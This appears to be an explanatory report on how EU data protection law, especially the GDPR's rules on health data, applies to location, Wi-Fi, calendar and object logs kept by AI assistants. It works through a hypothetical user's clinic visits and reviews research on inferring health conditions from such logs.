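# Data minimisation and purpose limitation for personal sensor logs used by AI assistants under health privacy law

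## What personal sensor logs are and who is responsible for them

A personal sensor log is a time-stamped record of a person's location, nearby Wi-Fi networks, calendar entries or household objects. AI assistants keep these logs to remind people of appointments, find lost objects and plan journeys. Several privacy laws treat the logs as health data when they show, for example, that someone goes to a clinic every fortnight or has stopped opening a pill box, even though they are not medical records written by a doctor or held by a hospital.

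Two legal duties limit what the company behind an assistant may do with a log. Purpose limitation requires the company to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use them later in a way incompatible with those purposes. Data minimisation allows it to process only personal data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for a stated purpose. In the European Union, both duties come from Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main data protection law, which has applied since 2018. How much these duties require depends on what the logs contain and who is responsible for them.

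### The four logs

| Log | What one entry typically holds | Everyday task |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Time, latitude and longitude, estimated error in metres, often speed and heading | Working out how long the trip to an appointment will take |
| Wi-Fi | Time, and for each access point in range its network name, hardware address and signal strength | Placing the phone indoors, where satellite signals are weak |
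| Calendar | Title, start and end, often an address, other people's names and notes | Knowing that an appointment exists, when and where |
| Object | Name of the object, the place where a sensor last detected it, the time, sometimes an event such as "opened" | Finding the keys |

In practice the logs overlap. According to Google's account of location data, a "GPS" position on an Android phone is an estimate that draws on satellites, mobile networks, Wi-Fi and motion sensors. A Wi-Fi scan contains no coordinates, but someone can turn it into a position by looking up the access points on a map of their locations. Google and Apple both maintain such maps from reports that phones send periodically. Google attaches a temporary rotating identifier to the reports, while Apple's *Location Services & Privacy* describes them as anonymous and encrypted. Anyone who has a Wi-Fi log and access to such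 a map therefore has a location log, even for a phone with GPS switched off.

A person usually writes the calendar, and its entries contain words, such as a doctor's name, while the other three contain measurements. The calendar is also of little use without other data. For example, a reminder to leave in time combines the hour and address in the calendar with the phone's current location, and Apple lists alerts about "when to leave for your next appointment" among its uses of location.

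Object logs come from several kinds of hardware. A nearby Apple device can pick up the Bluetooth signal from a tag such as Apple's AirTag and report an approximate location to the owner, according to Apple's *Find My & Privacy*. A camera can record the shelf where the keys last appeared. A contact sensor on a lid records when someone opens the lid, so it logs behaviour as well as position.

### Ana's assistant

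Ana, a hypothetical user, has an assistant that reminds her when to leave and finds her keys. It stores a GPS fix every minute (1,440 a day) and a Wi-Fi scan every five minutes (288 a day). It also stores her calendar, which includes the entry "Dr Weiss 14:00", and the positions of 20 household objects, including a pill box. Every second Tuesday, Ana spends two hours in a building that houses a dentist and an oncology clinic.

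Each visit produces 120 GPS fixes and 24 Wi-Fi scans. Over a year, 26 visits account for 3,120 of the 525,600 fixes in the GPS log, about 0.6%. No entry contains a diagnosis, and Ana has told the assistant nothing about her health. She may be having a long course of dental work, or driving a relative to treatment.

### What current assistants connect to and store

Ana's assistant is a composite of existing parts. The companies' own documentation is the most direct public account of what they collect, but it only states their policies and doesn't independently verify what they collect in practice.

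Gemini, Google's assistant, can draw on emails, files, calendar events and photos from apps that the user connects, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying answers, last updated in October 2026. Gemini always collects some location data. By default this is the general area that Google derives from the IP address, or the home and work addresses in the user's account; with permission it is the phone's precise location. Google states that before it stores a precise device location in the Gemini activity record, it coarsens the location to an area of more than 3 square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. Google keeps the record for 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. It keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, without a link to the account, even if the user deletes the originals. Coarsening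 does not change the text of a chat, so if Ana types the clinic's address to ask for directions, the address remains in the chat.

A newer feature, Personal Intelligence, lets Gemini combine material from Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos and YouTube with saved Search and Maps data. As of March 2026, Google offered it only to adult subscribers in the United States. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes the connections as off by default.

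The closest Google product to Ana's GPS log is Timeline, a Maps setting that is also off by default. Once a user turns it on, each signed-in phone regularly saves its precise location, even when no Google app is open. A phone saves several locations a minute during navigation and one every few hours when idle, so Ana's rate of one a minute is within that range. Google says users can add an encrypted backup on its servers.

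When Google Maps identifies a visit to a place that it classes as "particularly personal", it soon deletes the visit from Timeline. Google's list of examples includes fertility centres, abortion clinics and addiction treatment centres. Oncology clinics are not on the list, although it is open-ended, and a rule based on place is hard to apply to a building that oncologists share with a dentist. Maps can also delete only the visits it recognises, and other settings may still save searches for the clinic or photos taken there.

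Apple's equivalent is Significant Locations & Routes, which records where an iPhone's owner has recently been, when and how often, and the routes there. The record is end-to-end encrypted when it passes between the owner's devices, and Apple says this prevents it from reading the record. In June 2026 Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant that searches a user's messages, emails and photos. The company planned a beta release for later in the year, initially excluding iPhones and iPads in the EU. Siri AI runs on Apple Intelligence, which uses information on the device, such as upcoming calendar events, and sends more demanding requests to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. Apple states that these servers keep nothing after returning the result.

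Apple's February 2026 terms for Siri, which predate the rebuild, allow more storage. Under *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, Apple stores transcripts of requests, along with the phone's approximate location if the user has turned on location for Siri. It files them under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and may keep them for up to two years. The phone may also send Apple the names of alarms and reminder lists, which for some people will include the name of a medicine.

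ChatGPT obtains such material mainly through connections to other services. Once a user links Google Calendar, ChatGPT can fetch the data it needs for a request. OpenAI says an ordinary connection does not automatically create a synced index, but Memory, the feature that carries details from one conversation to the next, may still use what ChatGPT reads there. OpenAI also says that apps ChatGPT uses may receive the user's approximate location, and a more precise one only if the user enables it.

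In real products, the single log in Ana's example would be several records controlled by separate settings. A Google user who turns off the Gemini activity record may still have Timeline running, and disconnecting an app does not delete what Gemini has already saved from it.

### Personal data, controllers and processors

The GDPR applies to personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as any information relating to "an identified or identifiable natural person". *AI Meets the GDPR* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, points out that the information need not be private or sensitive. Its holder also doesn't need to know the person's name. In the *Breyer* case, which the chapter recounts, a website operator logged visitors' changing IP addresses. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the addresses were personal data because the operator had a realistic legal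 route to the internet provider's records, which could link each address to a subscriber. The addresses would not have been personal data if identifying the visitors had been prohibited by law or had taken disproportionate time, cost and labour.

All four of Ana's logs easily meet this definition, because the assistant keeps them as a record about her. They still meet it after coarsening, because an entry in her account is information about her even if it gives only an area with 1,000 users, which could not by itself single her out. The logs also cover other people. "Dr Weiss 14:00" is personal data about Dr Weiss, and a camera used to find keys will record whoever else lives in the flat.

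The controller is whoever decides why and how personal data are processed, and it has nearly all of the GDPR's obligations. *AI Meets the GDPR* identifies the controller by who decides which data to process, how long to keep them, who receives them and whom they describe. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and may decide practical matters such as the type of storage hardware. Ana's provider chose the one-minute interval and the retention period, so it is the controller of the log. A cloud company that only stores the provider's backups is a processor. These roles depend on who actually has influence over the processing, even if a contract labels the parties differently.

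One company can be both a processor and a controller. *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, includes the example of a bank whose customers manage their accounts by voice. The bank is the controller and the assistant's designer is its processor. If the designer also uses the data to improve its speech recognition, it becomes the controller for that use. The same reasoning would apply if Dr Weiss's practice offered a booking app inside Ana's assistant. Ana would be dealing with two controllers, and a deletion request to one would not automatically reach the other.

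### The household exemption and data that stay on the device

Under Article 2(2)(c), the GDPR does not apply to a natural person's "purely personal or household activity". The exemption covers Ana when she looks up where she was last Tuesday or asks which drawer her partner put the keys in, so she needs no legal basis and does not have to give anyone a privacy notice. But the Court of Justice refused the exemption in 2003 to a Swedish parish volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public web page, and in 2014 to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street. Ana could lose it too if she published footage from her key-finding camera or wore the camera outdoors.

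The provider cannot rely on the household exemption that covers Ana, because it is a company, not a natural person, and it runs the assistant as a business. Recital 18 of the GDPR confirms that the law still applies to controllers and processors who "provide the means" for household processing. A software maker could fall outside that wording if it is neither a controller nor a processor, which depends partly on whether the data ever leave Ana's phone.

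If the provider sells the software and receives no data back, it looks much like the maker of a paper diary. It has nothing to reuse, lose or hand over. Ana does the processing, and the exemption covers her, so on this view neither data minimisation nor purpose limitation applies to anyone.

The objection is that control depends on who makes the decisions, and a company can make them without holding a copy of the data. The Court of Justice has treated a religious community as joint controller of the data that its members collected while preaching door to door, because the community organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching. A provider whose software sets what the phone records, how often and for how long has arguably decided just as much. The comparison with a diary seems fair if Ana can change those settings herself and the software sends nothing back to the company, but it is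 much weaker if either condition fails.

Under a second EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, anyone who stores information on a user's device or reads information from it needs consent, unless doing so is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. The EDPB noted in 2021 that assistants able to work locally would require reassessing how the directive applies.

Current products seldom rely on local processing alone. Google stores Timeline data on the user's devices but states that it can use the data to improve its services, "including ads products". Apple's cloud servers discard a request after answering it, but a server that reads Ana's calendar for two seconds has still processed her data, because the GDPR's definition of processing covers use as well as storage.

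The main American health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), starts from who holds the data, whereas EU law starts from the data themselves, whoever the controller is. HIPAA binds health care providers, health plans and clearinghouses, and the firms that handle health information for them. If Ana lived in Boston, "Dr Weiss 14:00" in the practice's booking system would normally fall under HIPAA. The same words in the calendar on her phone, which an assistant company reads at her request, generally would not.

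## What location, Wi-Fi, calendar and object logs reveal about health

Ana's logs contain no diagnosis, but software can infer information about her health from them in four main ways: by looking up the places she visits, recognising repeated appointments, combining several logs, or detecting a change in how she moves, sleeps or handles objects. The first three need little more than a map, a directory and some counting. Detecting illness from a change in behaviour requires a statistical model of how ill people differ from healthy ones, and such models have performed much worse in large, varied groups than in the small studies that made them popular.

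### Looking up a place

Geocoding software can turn a pair of GPS coordinates into an address or the name of a business. *From Coordinates to Context* (2025), a study of how to recognise stress from phone data, describes a system that does this without sending the coordinates to an outside company. The system looks up each location in OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world, and a large language model helps sort the results into categories such as home, work, school or recreation. The researchers meant this as a privacy measure, because they can then delete the coordinates. Whether it protects anyone depends on the categories, since an outsider can learn far more about a person's health from "cancer clinic" than from "recreation".

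In Ana's case, the lookup returns one building with two places she could have visited, the dentist and the oncology clinic. GPS alone probably can't show which one she was in, because both are indoors, but her Wi-Fi log might. If "Oncology Guest" was the strongest network for two hours, she was probably in the clinic. If the network had a neutral name such as "Suite 300", identifying the office would also require checking the building's directory.

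Other apps have access to similar data. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, list Wi-Fi connection information among the data that YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and WhatsApp collect, according to the apps' Google Play entries. They also note that the software used to match coordinates to street addresses sometimes gets the address wrong, which makes every conclusion based on that address wrong too.

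### Recognising a schedule

A single trip to that building would reveal very little, but Ana goes every second Tuesday and stays two hours each time. That schedule fits many chemotherapy regimens, which repeat every two or three weeks, while few dental treatments take two hours a fortnight for a whole year. She also probably doesn't work there, since staff would come in on most days. Software can find the pattern just by grouping the GPS fixes by place and counting the days between visits.

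Calendars make health even easier to infer, because people write down what an appointment is for. Radway and colleagues used a language model to analyse volunteers' calendars. It inferred continuing mental health treatment from one person's frequent entries for "Counseling appointment" and "Psychiatrist appointment". It inferred from a recurring entry pairing a name with "ozempic" that the user or someone close to them regularly took Ozempic, a drug for type 2 diabetes that people also use to lose weight. The volunteers rated both inferences as accurate.

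Ana's shorter entry, "Dr Weiss 14:00", doesn't include a specialty, but public directories of doctors usually list one. If Dr Weiss is an oncologist, the dental explanation is hard to defend.

### Combining the logs

Each of Ana's logs supplies details missing from another. GPS shows which building she visited, a network name may identify the clinic, the calendar shows which doctor she saw, and the pill box suggests she is taking pills at home.

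The pill box is weak evidence by itself. *Using Continuous Passive Assessment Technology to Describe Health and Behavior Patterns*, a case series on older adults before and after a cancer diagnosis, used an electronic pillbox with seven compartments that registers each opening and closing. From this the researchers calculated how many times a day each person opened a compartment and the time of the first opening. Neither measure identifies the medicine, and Ana's box could hold vitamins. But if she opened it several times a day for three days after each Tuesday visit and then left it alone until the next one, the pattern would look a lot like the schedule for tablets that accompany an infusion.

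Even all four logs together may not show who is ill. If Ana drives her father to treatment and looks after his tablets, her logs could look the same as they would if she were the patient.

Radway and colleagues provide the most direct test of how well a language model draws inferences from this kind of data. They recruited 465 adults in the United States, who installed an app called PRIVA-SEE and let it upload up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, their contacts, their current location and ten photos. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, drew inferences from the text and location data, and a related model analysed the photos. A further step picked the five inferences per person that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right, and the participants then rated them.

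Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate and another 16.7% as somewhat accurate. When the model's stated reasoning cited calendar entries or reminders, 59.3% were rated accurate. Of all inferences, 8.5% concerned medical conditions, 2.6% mental health and 0.3% reproductive health. The accuracy rates cover every subject, including income and religion, so they don't measure accuracy on health alone. The study also doesn't show how many illnesses the system missed, because participants rated only the inferences it produced.

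The mistakes resemble the doubt about Ana and her father. Of the inaccurate inferences, 11.9% were true of somebody else, such as a spouse, and 18.7% had the timing wrong, often because the fact was no longer true. The model frequently hedged by attributing a condition to "you or someone close to you". Sometimes the calendar contained enough detail to show who had the condition. One participant's entries included oncology and cardiology appointments, blood tests and a tilt table test, and the model correctly inferred that a family member had cancer.

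Radway and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what a large company could do, which seems right for an assistant like Ana's. PRIVA-SEE received one current location and no history, so it could not have found her 26 visits. Its models were also much weaker than the best available in 2026.

Removing the names of illnesses from a calendar wouldn't prevent such inferences. *InferPriv* (2026), a test of whether AI assistants reveal health conditions indirectly, separates words that disclose a condition from everyday clues that point to it. For pregnancy, the clues include pasteurised food, non-alcoholic drinks, an aisle seat and access to a restroom. For type 1 diabetes, they include carbohydrate counts and a mini-fridge for medication. Someone planning a trip would give an assistant these details, and most of them, such as a preference for an aisle seat, reveal nothing about health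 on their own.

Companies inferred health information from everyday records long before language models. In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, Solove (2026) cites a 2012 newspaper account of how the retailer Target identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins. He also cites an overview of 327 inference studies that lists health among the attributes researchers have inferred. A language model can apply general medical knowledge to one person's calendar without the analyst and large sales database that Target needed.

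### Less movement: phone location and depression

Suppose Ana starts going out less. Her GPS log would show shorter distances, fewer places and more time at home, and her Wi-Fi log would show her home network for more of each day. Loss of interest and fatigue are symptoms of depression, so researchers have tried to detect depression from these measures.

*PULSE* (2026), a study in which language-model agents read phone data from cancer survivors, traces the idea to StudentLife, which linked college students' phone data to depression, stress and grades. The early studies were small. One in 2015 followed 28 people for two weeks. Another in 2016 found that, among 48 students, those who visited fewer places had more symptoms (a correlation of −0.38, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one).

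The link between location data and depressive symptoms looked weaker once researchers pooled the studies. *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms* (Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues, 2024) combined 19 studies with 2,930 participants. The strongest correlation reported in its summary was −0.25, between symptoms and distance travelled. The correlation with time at home was 0.10. Squaring these correlations shows that symptoms share about 6% of their variation with distance and 1% with time at home. Fifteen of the 19 studies were too small to detect a weak correlation reliably. There were also signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, in which case even these correlations overstate the link.

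A correlation across a group also does not guarantee correct judgements about individuals. Researchers usually measure how well a model makes those judgements with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

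In *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the same prediction procedure on two groups who used the same mood-tracking app. Among 57 students on one campus, GPS data separated those with at least mild depressive symptoms from the rest with an AUC of 0.82. Among 5,262 users across the United States, the AUC was 0.57. Demographic details such as age and gender did slightly better than GPS in the large group, at 0.59.

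The variety of people in a nationwide sample probably explains only part of the drop in accuracy. Students on one campus live alike, so a student who stays in stands out, while a nationwide sample includes night-shift workers, pensioners and people who drive for a living. If that were the only reason, separate models for similar people should have restored the accuracy. Müller and colleagues trained one for each of many subgroups, by age, education, urban or rural home and so on, but the average AUC was 0.52. Restricting the analysis to people with more GPS records didn't reliably help either. With only 57 students, some of the original 0.82 may have been luck.

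GLOBEM, a benchmark project, tested 18 algorithms on four sets of long-term phone data. According to *PULSE*, many of the results were close to chance when a model trained on one dataset was used to detect depression in another. *OAK-Mind* (2026), which uses language models to infer changes in mental health from phone data, also describes large gaps between GLOBEM's results within a dataset and across datasets.

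Research from 2025 and 2026 has been more careful and has reached more modest conclusions. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction*, a 2025 review of studies that followed people with diagnosed depression for at least 12 weeks, found nine that met its criteria, with 45 to 2,200 participants each. Only one successfully distinguished between worsening, relapse and recovery. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a review from July 2026, reports that the median sample in the field is about 60 people and that only 2% of studies tested their model on an outside group. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, published in September 2026, found ten studies, none of which had tested its model in an independent group of pregnant women or new parents.

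In *The Digital Mental Health Study assessed feasibility of large-scale digital sensing*, Douglas, Congdon and colleagues (2026) describe a project by the University of California, Los Angeles, and Apple that collected iPhone and Apple Watch data from 4,539 people for up to a year. About 73% of them completed it, so collecting data this way is workable at that scale. Douglas and colleagues say nobody has yet shown convincingly that such data are useful for mental health research and care. Their study is the best placed to settle the matter, but it hasn't yet reported any predictions.

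Unlike most of these studies, an assistant can compare Ana with her own past instead of with strangers, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, a one-year study from August 2026, tried to predict each participant's daily symptoms using only earlier data. Phone and watch data improved on a simple personal baseline for some participants and not for others. Such personal models are also trained on symptom scores that participants report, and Ana has never given her assistant any. The assistant could detect that she goes out less than in spring, but it could not tell whether the cause was depression, treatment, a sprained ankle or a new job at home.

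### Driving, pill boxes and cognitive decline

Everyday logs should also reveal memory and planning problems, and some of the results are stronger. *Early Detours* (Chen, Carr and colleagues, 2025) followed 321 drivers aged 65 or over using GPS recorders in their cars. Of these drivers, 56 had mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes dementia. The two groups drove much alike at the start, but over 40 months the impaired drivers cut back faster on trips, distance and variety of destinations. Driving data alone distinguished the groups with an AUC of 0.82.

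That is the same figure Müller and colleagues obtained from their 57 students, and nobody has yet tested it in a comparable way. *Daily driving patterns may signal early cognitive decline in older adults* (2025), epocrates' summary of the journal version for clinicians, notes that the sample was homogeneous and the study had no outside validation. The much larger LongROAD study in the United States recorded the driving of 2,977 older people, 64 of whom had or developed mild cognitive impairment or dementia. According to *Sensor-Detected Differences in Behaviors of Older Drivers*, age was the strongest predictor in that study, ahead of anything the recorder measured. The evidence for phones is thinner. *Mobility-Based Smartphone Digital Phenotypes* reports moderate correlations between older adults' GPS patterns and their scores on cognitive tests, but none held up after the researchers corrected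 for the number of comparisons.

In one study of object logs, researchers recorded when 64 cognitively healthy older adults opened their pillboxes over about two years. *Digital Endpoints for Assessing Instrumental Activities of Daily Living* reports that those who went on to develop mild cognitive impairment opened them 19 minutes later in the day each month relative to the others, and at more variable times. At that rate, the gap would approach four hours after a year. Both groups also became worse at taking their medicine, so missed doses alone would have been a poor sign of impairment.

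Rawtaer, Mahendran and colleagues (2020) found less with equipment similar to Ana's. In *Early Detection of Mild Cognitive Impairment With In-Home Sensors*, they used motion, door and bed sensors, a medication box and Bluetooth tags to observe 49 older people in Singapore for two months. They also tracked how often people forgot their keys and wallets. Participants with mild cognitive impairment moved less, woke more often at night and forgot their medicine more, but none of these differences was statistically significant, as the review *Clinical Outcomes of Passive Sensors in Remote Monitoring* reports. With 49 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect. In a larger and longer successor study, *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Early Cognitive Decline*, Moon, Abdul Jabbar and colleagues (2026) plan to follow 200 people. They had enrolled 138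 by June 2025 and had not begun the full analysis.

### Language models and numeric logs

Language models work well with text such as calendar entries, but until recently they were poor with long columns of numbers. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a 2024 test in which models reasoned about raw numeric series little better than chance. It also cites evidence that models answer factual questions about wearable data far better when they write and run a short program than when they read the figures directly. An assistant that can do this could easily calculate Ana's average time at home for each month.

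However, better arithmetic doesn't solve the problem Müller and colleagues encountered. If depressed and healthy people in a varied population move in much the same way, even a skilled reading of their GPS logs won't tell them apart. A language model adds most when it can also use other material, such as a calendar entry that explains why Ana stayed at home in March.

### How often a detector would be right

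When a condition is rare, even a good detector is usually wrong about the people it flags. For example, if 5% of an assistant's 10,000 users have a condition, a detector with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags 80% of the users who have it and clears 80% of those who don't. It therefore flags 400 users correctly and 1,900 wrongly.

| | Detector flags | Detector does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
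| Has the condition | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Does not have it | 1,900 | 7,600 | 9,500 |
| Total | 2,300 | 7,700 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,300 people it flags, 400 have the condition, or about 17%. In general, the share of correct flags is

(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

A prevalence of 5% is realistic for depression, since Terhorst and colleagues put the global figure at 4.4%. At 5% prevalence and the same sensitivity, the detector would need a specificity of nearly 96% for half of its flags to be correct.

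The assumed accuracy is also optimistic. Müller and colleagues found an AUC of 0.57 nationwide. If the scores of ill and healthy users follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC and 80% specificity would flag only about 28% of the people with the condition. About 7% of its flags would be correct, compared with 5% if users were picked at random.

A detector's flags can be correct far more often in a study than in everyday use if the condition is more common among the study's participants. Douglas and colleagues deliberately recruited people across the whole range of severity, so 47% of their participants scored above a common threshold for depression. A detector with 80% sensitivity and specificity would be right in about 78% of its flags in that group. Age also matters because it affects prevalence. Moon and colleagues put the prevalence of mild cognitive impairment at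 6% to 20% among people aged 60 to 89, and at 20%, half of the same detector's flags would be correct. They also cite a pooled sensitivity of 84% for sensors that detect the condition, but without a specificity, it is impossible to estimate how many healthy people the sensors would flag.

A flag that is right 17% of the time would be useless as a diagnosis, but it still more than triples the probability that a given user is ill, and an advertiser might pay for that. Neither point settles how probable an inference must be before the law protects it.

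Ana's phone recorded her presence in the clinic building 120 times per visit, so nobody has to estimate it from other people's habits. Brokers have sold records of visits to medical offices without using any model of illness. Someone interpreting these records could still pick the wrong suite or the wrong family member, but more data about Ana can often correct those errors. In contrast, Müller and colleagues found that more GPS records did little to improve a weak detector of depression.

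## When a log counts as health data in EU law

EU law protects health information even when it has to be deduced from a log, but neither the legislation nor the courts have set a minimum probability for the deduction. Article 4(15) of the GDPR defines data concerning health as personal data "related to the physical or mental health of a natural person" that "reveal information about his or her health status". The definition includes data about the provision of health care services. Recital 35, which helps to interpret the definition, adds that the information may concern past, current or future health.

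Article 9(1) prohibits processing data concerning health and other special category data, such as data revealing ethnic origin or political opinions. Article 9(2) lists ten exceptions. Ana's provider can process her ordinary personal data if it has a legal basis, but it can't process her health data unless one of those exceptions also applies.

Most of the disagreement is about the word "reveal". A hospital letter naming Ana's illness would reveal her health status on any reading, but her GPS log reveals it only to someone who looks up the address and draws a conclusion. In three judgments between 2022 and 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) chose the broader reading, which includes health information that has to be inferred.

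### A partner's name, a website visit and a medicine order

*OT* (C-184/20) concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including their partner's name. An ethics commission published the declarations online. OT, the director of an environmental body, did not file one and challenged the commission's finding that he had broken the law. In August 2022 the Court held that publishing a partner's name could indirectly disclose the declarant's sexual orientation, so it counted as processing special category data. The Court reasoned that data can "reveal" something even if the reader has to deduce it or compare the data with other information.

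The Court rejected the argument that data "concerning" health need a more direct link than data "revealing" political opinions, although the different wording in Article 9(1) might suggest this. It did so partly because Article 4(15) itself defines data concerning health by what they reveal.

In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), decided in July 2023, the Court of Justice held that recording a visit to a website is processing special category data if the record can reveal, for example, information about the visitor's health. The GDPR's general prohibition on processing such data applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. The case arose from a 2019 order by the German competition authority that barred Meta from combining Facebook users' data with data about their activity elsewhere without their consent. Meta collected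 some of the outside data through tools on other companies' websites, such as the "Like" button. The Court of Justice left the German court to decide whether Meta's data could reveal special category information.

The Court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when it collects them, one sensitive item is enough to bring the whole dataset under the prohibition. Of the three judgments, this one is closest to Ana's situation, because a record of visited websites resembles a record of visited places. Her case may be stronger, because someone who spends two hours in an oncology clinic is less likely to be there out of curiosity than someone who reads about an illness online.

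The Court applied the same reasoning to health in *ND v DR* (C-21/23, 2024), known as *Lindenapotheke*. A German pharmacist had been selling pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon since 2017. Customers entered their name, a delivery address and details of the product. A competitor sued under unfair competition law, arguing that the pharmacist should first have obtained customers' consent to process their health data. Two German courts agreed. The Federal Court of Justice then asked the CJEU whether the order details still counted as health data when the medicine needed no prescription and customers might be buying it for someone else.

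Advocate General Maciej Szpunar argued that orders for non-prescription medicines were not health data in an independent opinion he gave the Court in April 2024, before it ruled. He said that health data should permit a conclusion about someone's health with some degree of certainty. In his view, an order for a non-prescription medicine supports only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions, because the customer may be buying it for a relative or in case somebody falls ill.

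The Court disagreed that October. An order links a medicine and its uses to a person identified by name or address, which was enough to allow a deduction about health. The orders counted as health data even if there was only "a certain degree of probability" that the medicine was for the customer. If it was for somebody else, the order could reveal that person's health instead, for example when the parcel went to their home. As in *Meta*, neither the information's accuracy nor the seller's aim mattered. The Court also refused to distinguish between types of medicine, because that would weaken the high level of protection the law is meant to provide.

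Szpunar's objection still matters when the evidence is weaker. The Court's remark about probability concerned who would take a known medicine, and customers often buy medicines for themselves. The remark is hard to extend to a statistical model that raises the estimated probability of depression only slightly, as one based on GPS data probably would.

### Other possible tests

A narrower test would count a log as health data only when the provider uses it to learn about someone's health. An assistant that stored the clinic's address only to calculate when Ana should leave would then hold no health data until it began to look for signs of illness. An advantage of this test is that the provider's duties would depend on its own conduct.

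Companies have argued for comparable limits in court. *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy*, a November 2025 analysis by the privacy campaign group noyb, describes two failed attempts. Meta argued that political views counted only if a user had entered them in their profile, and the gay dating app Grindr argued that using it revealed nothing because straight people could download it too. A test based on use is also difficult to reconcile with the CJEU's repeated statement that the controller's aim is irrelevant.

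The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, set out an older test specifically for sensor data in a 2015 letter to the European Commission about health apps and devices. It counted raw sensor data as health data if someone could use them, alone or with other data, to draw a conclusion about a person's health or health risk. It required a demonstrable relationship between the data and the ability to determine some aspect of health. A single, unremarkable pulse reading would not normally meet the test, but readings collected over time might. Any conclusion a company actually drew about a person's health also counted as health data, even if wrong.

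### Applying the tests to Ana's logs

| Log | Can someone deduce health from it? (Court of Justice) | Does the provider use it to learn about health? | Is there a demonstrable link to health? (2015 test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Probably, from 26 visits to the clinic building | No, if it only plans journeys | Yes for clinic visits, doubtful for time spent at home |
| Wi-Fi | Yes if it contains "Oncology Guest", otherwise only with a map or directory | No, if it only locates the phone | As for GPS, once someone looks up the access points |
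| Calendar | Probably, because directories list Dr Weiss's specialty | No, if it only issues reminders to leave | The test for raw sensor data does not fit, but an oncology appointment is plainly medical |
| Object | Not from the keys, uncertain from the pill box | Yes, if it looks for missed doses | Possibly for the pill box, no for the keys |
| All four together | Yes | Depends on what the assistant does with them | Yes |

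Ana's GPS log cannot show whether she went to the dentist or the oncologist, but this probably doesn't affect whether Article 9 applies. Both provide health care, and Article 4(15) includes data about health care services. The uncertainty has more effect on how much the log reveals about her, and therefore on how badly a leak could hurt her.

Ana might be driving her father to treatment. Under *Lindenapotheke*, data can reveal the health of someone other than the user, but only if that person is identifiable. Her father would be identifiable from a calendar entry with his name, but not from a GPS track that only ends at a clinic. The track might still count as Ana's own health data if she were the more likely patient.

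The pill box is the weakest of the four examples. The customers in *Lindenapotheke* had ordered named medicines with known uses, whereas Ana's box could contain vitamins. But once the provider compares the box's openings with the clinic visits, the two logs together may suggest a course of treatment. Whether a record is health data can therefore depend on what else the system can compare it with. A provider that stores the logs separately but lets one assistant search them all would struggle to argue that nobody can combine them.

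The tests give less certain answers when a provider merely holds months of GPS data from which someone might try to detect depression. Under the 2015 test, there is a good argument against treating such a log as health data, because the link between GPS data and depression was so weak in the nationwide sample that Müller and colleagues studied. The CJEU's wording is broader, but it still requires data capable of revealing something about health. If the provider runs a detector and stores the result "possible depression" in Ana's account, that result is a statement about her mental health, so Article 9 would apply even if the statement were false.

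The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the three judgments do not bind its courts. Under guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, an inference is likely to be special category data if an organisation can draw it with reasonable certainty, deliberately tries to draw it, or intends to treat someone differently because of it. A possible inference that nobody tries to draw does not count. On this approach, "Dr Weiss 14:00" and 26 clinic visits would probably still qualify together, but the pill box alone would not. Months of GPS data would not count as evidence of depression unless the provider tried to infer depression from them.

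### What the provider needs before it can process health data

If a log contains health data, the provider needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9(2). The Court confirmed in 2023 that both are required, in a case about a German medical assessment service (C-667/21).

For a reminder service, the Article 6 basis could be the provider's contract with Ana, because the provider cannot remind her of appointments without reading her calendar. Article 9(2) has no equivalent exception for contracts with customers or for a company's legitimate interests, which many companies rely on to improve and secure their products. A provider with a valid basis for processing ordinary data may therefore still lack the exception it needs to process health data.

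The exception for medical care, Article 9(2)(h), covers diagnosis and treatment on the basis of law or a contract with a health professional. Those handling the data must be under a duty of professional secrecy. Dr Weiss's practice could rely on this exception for its booking system, but a general-purpose assistant usually could not. Another exception covers data that a person has manifestly made public, which seldom helps with a private log. The assistant must therefore normally rely on explicit consent under Article 9(2)(a).

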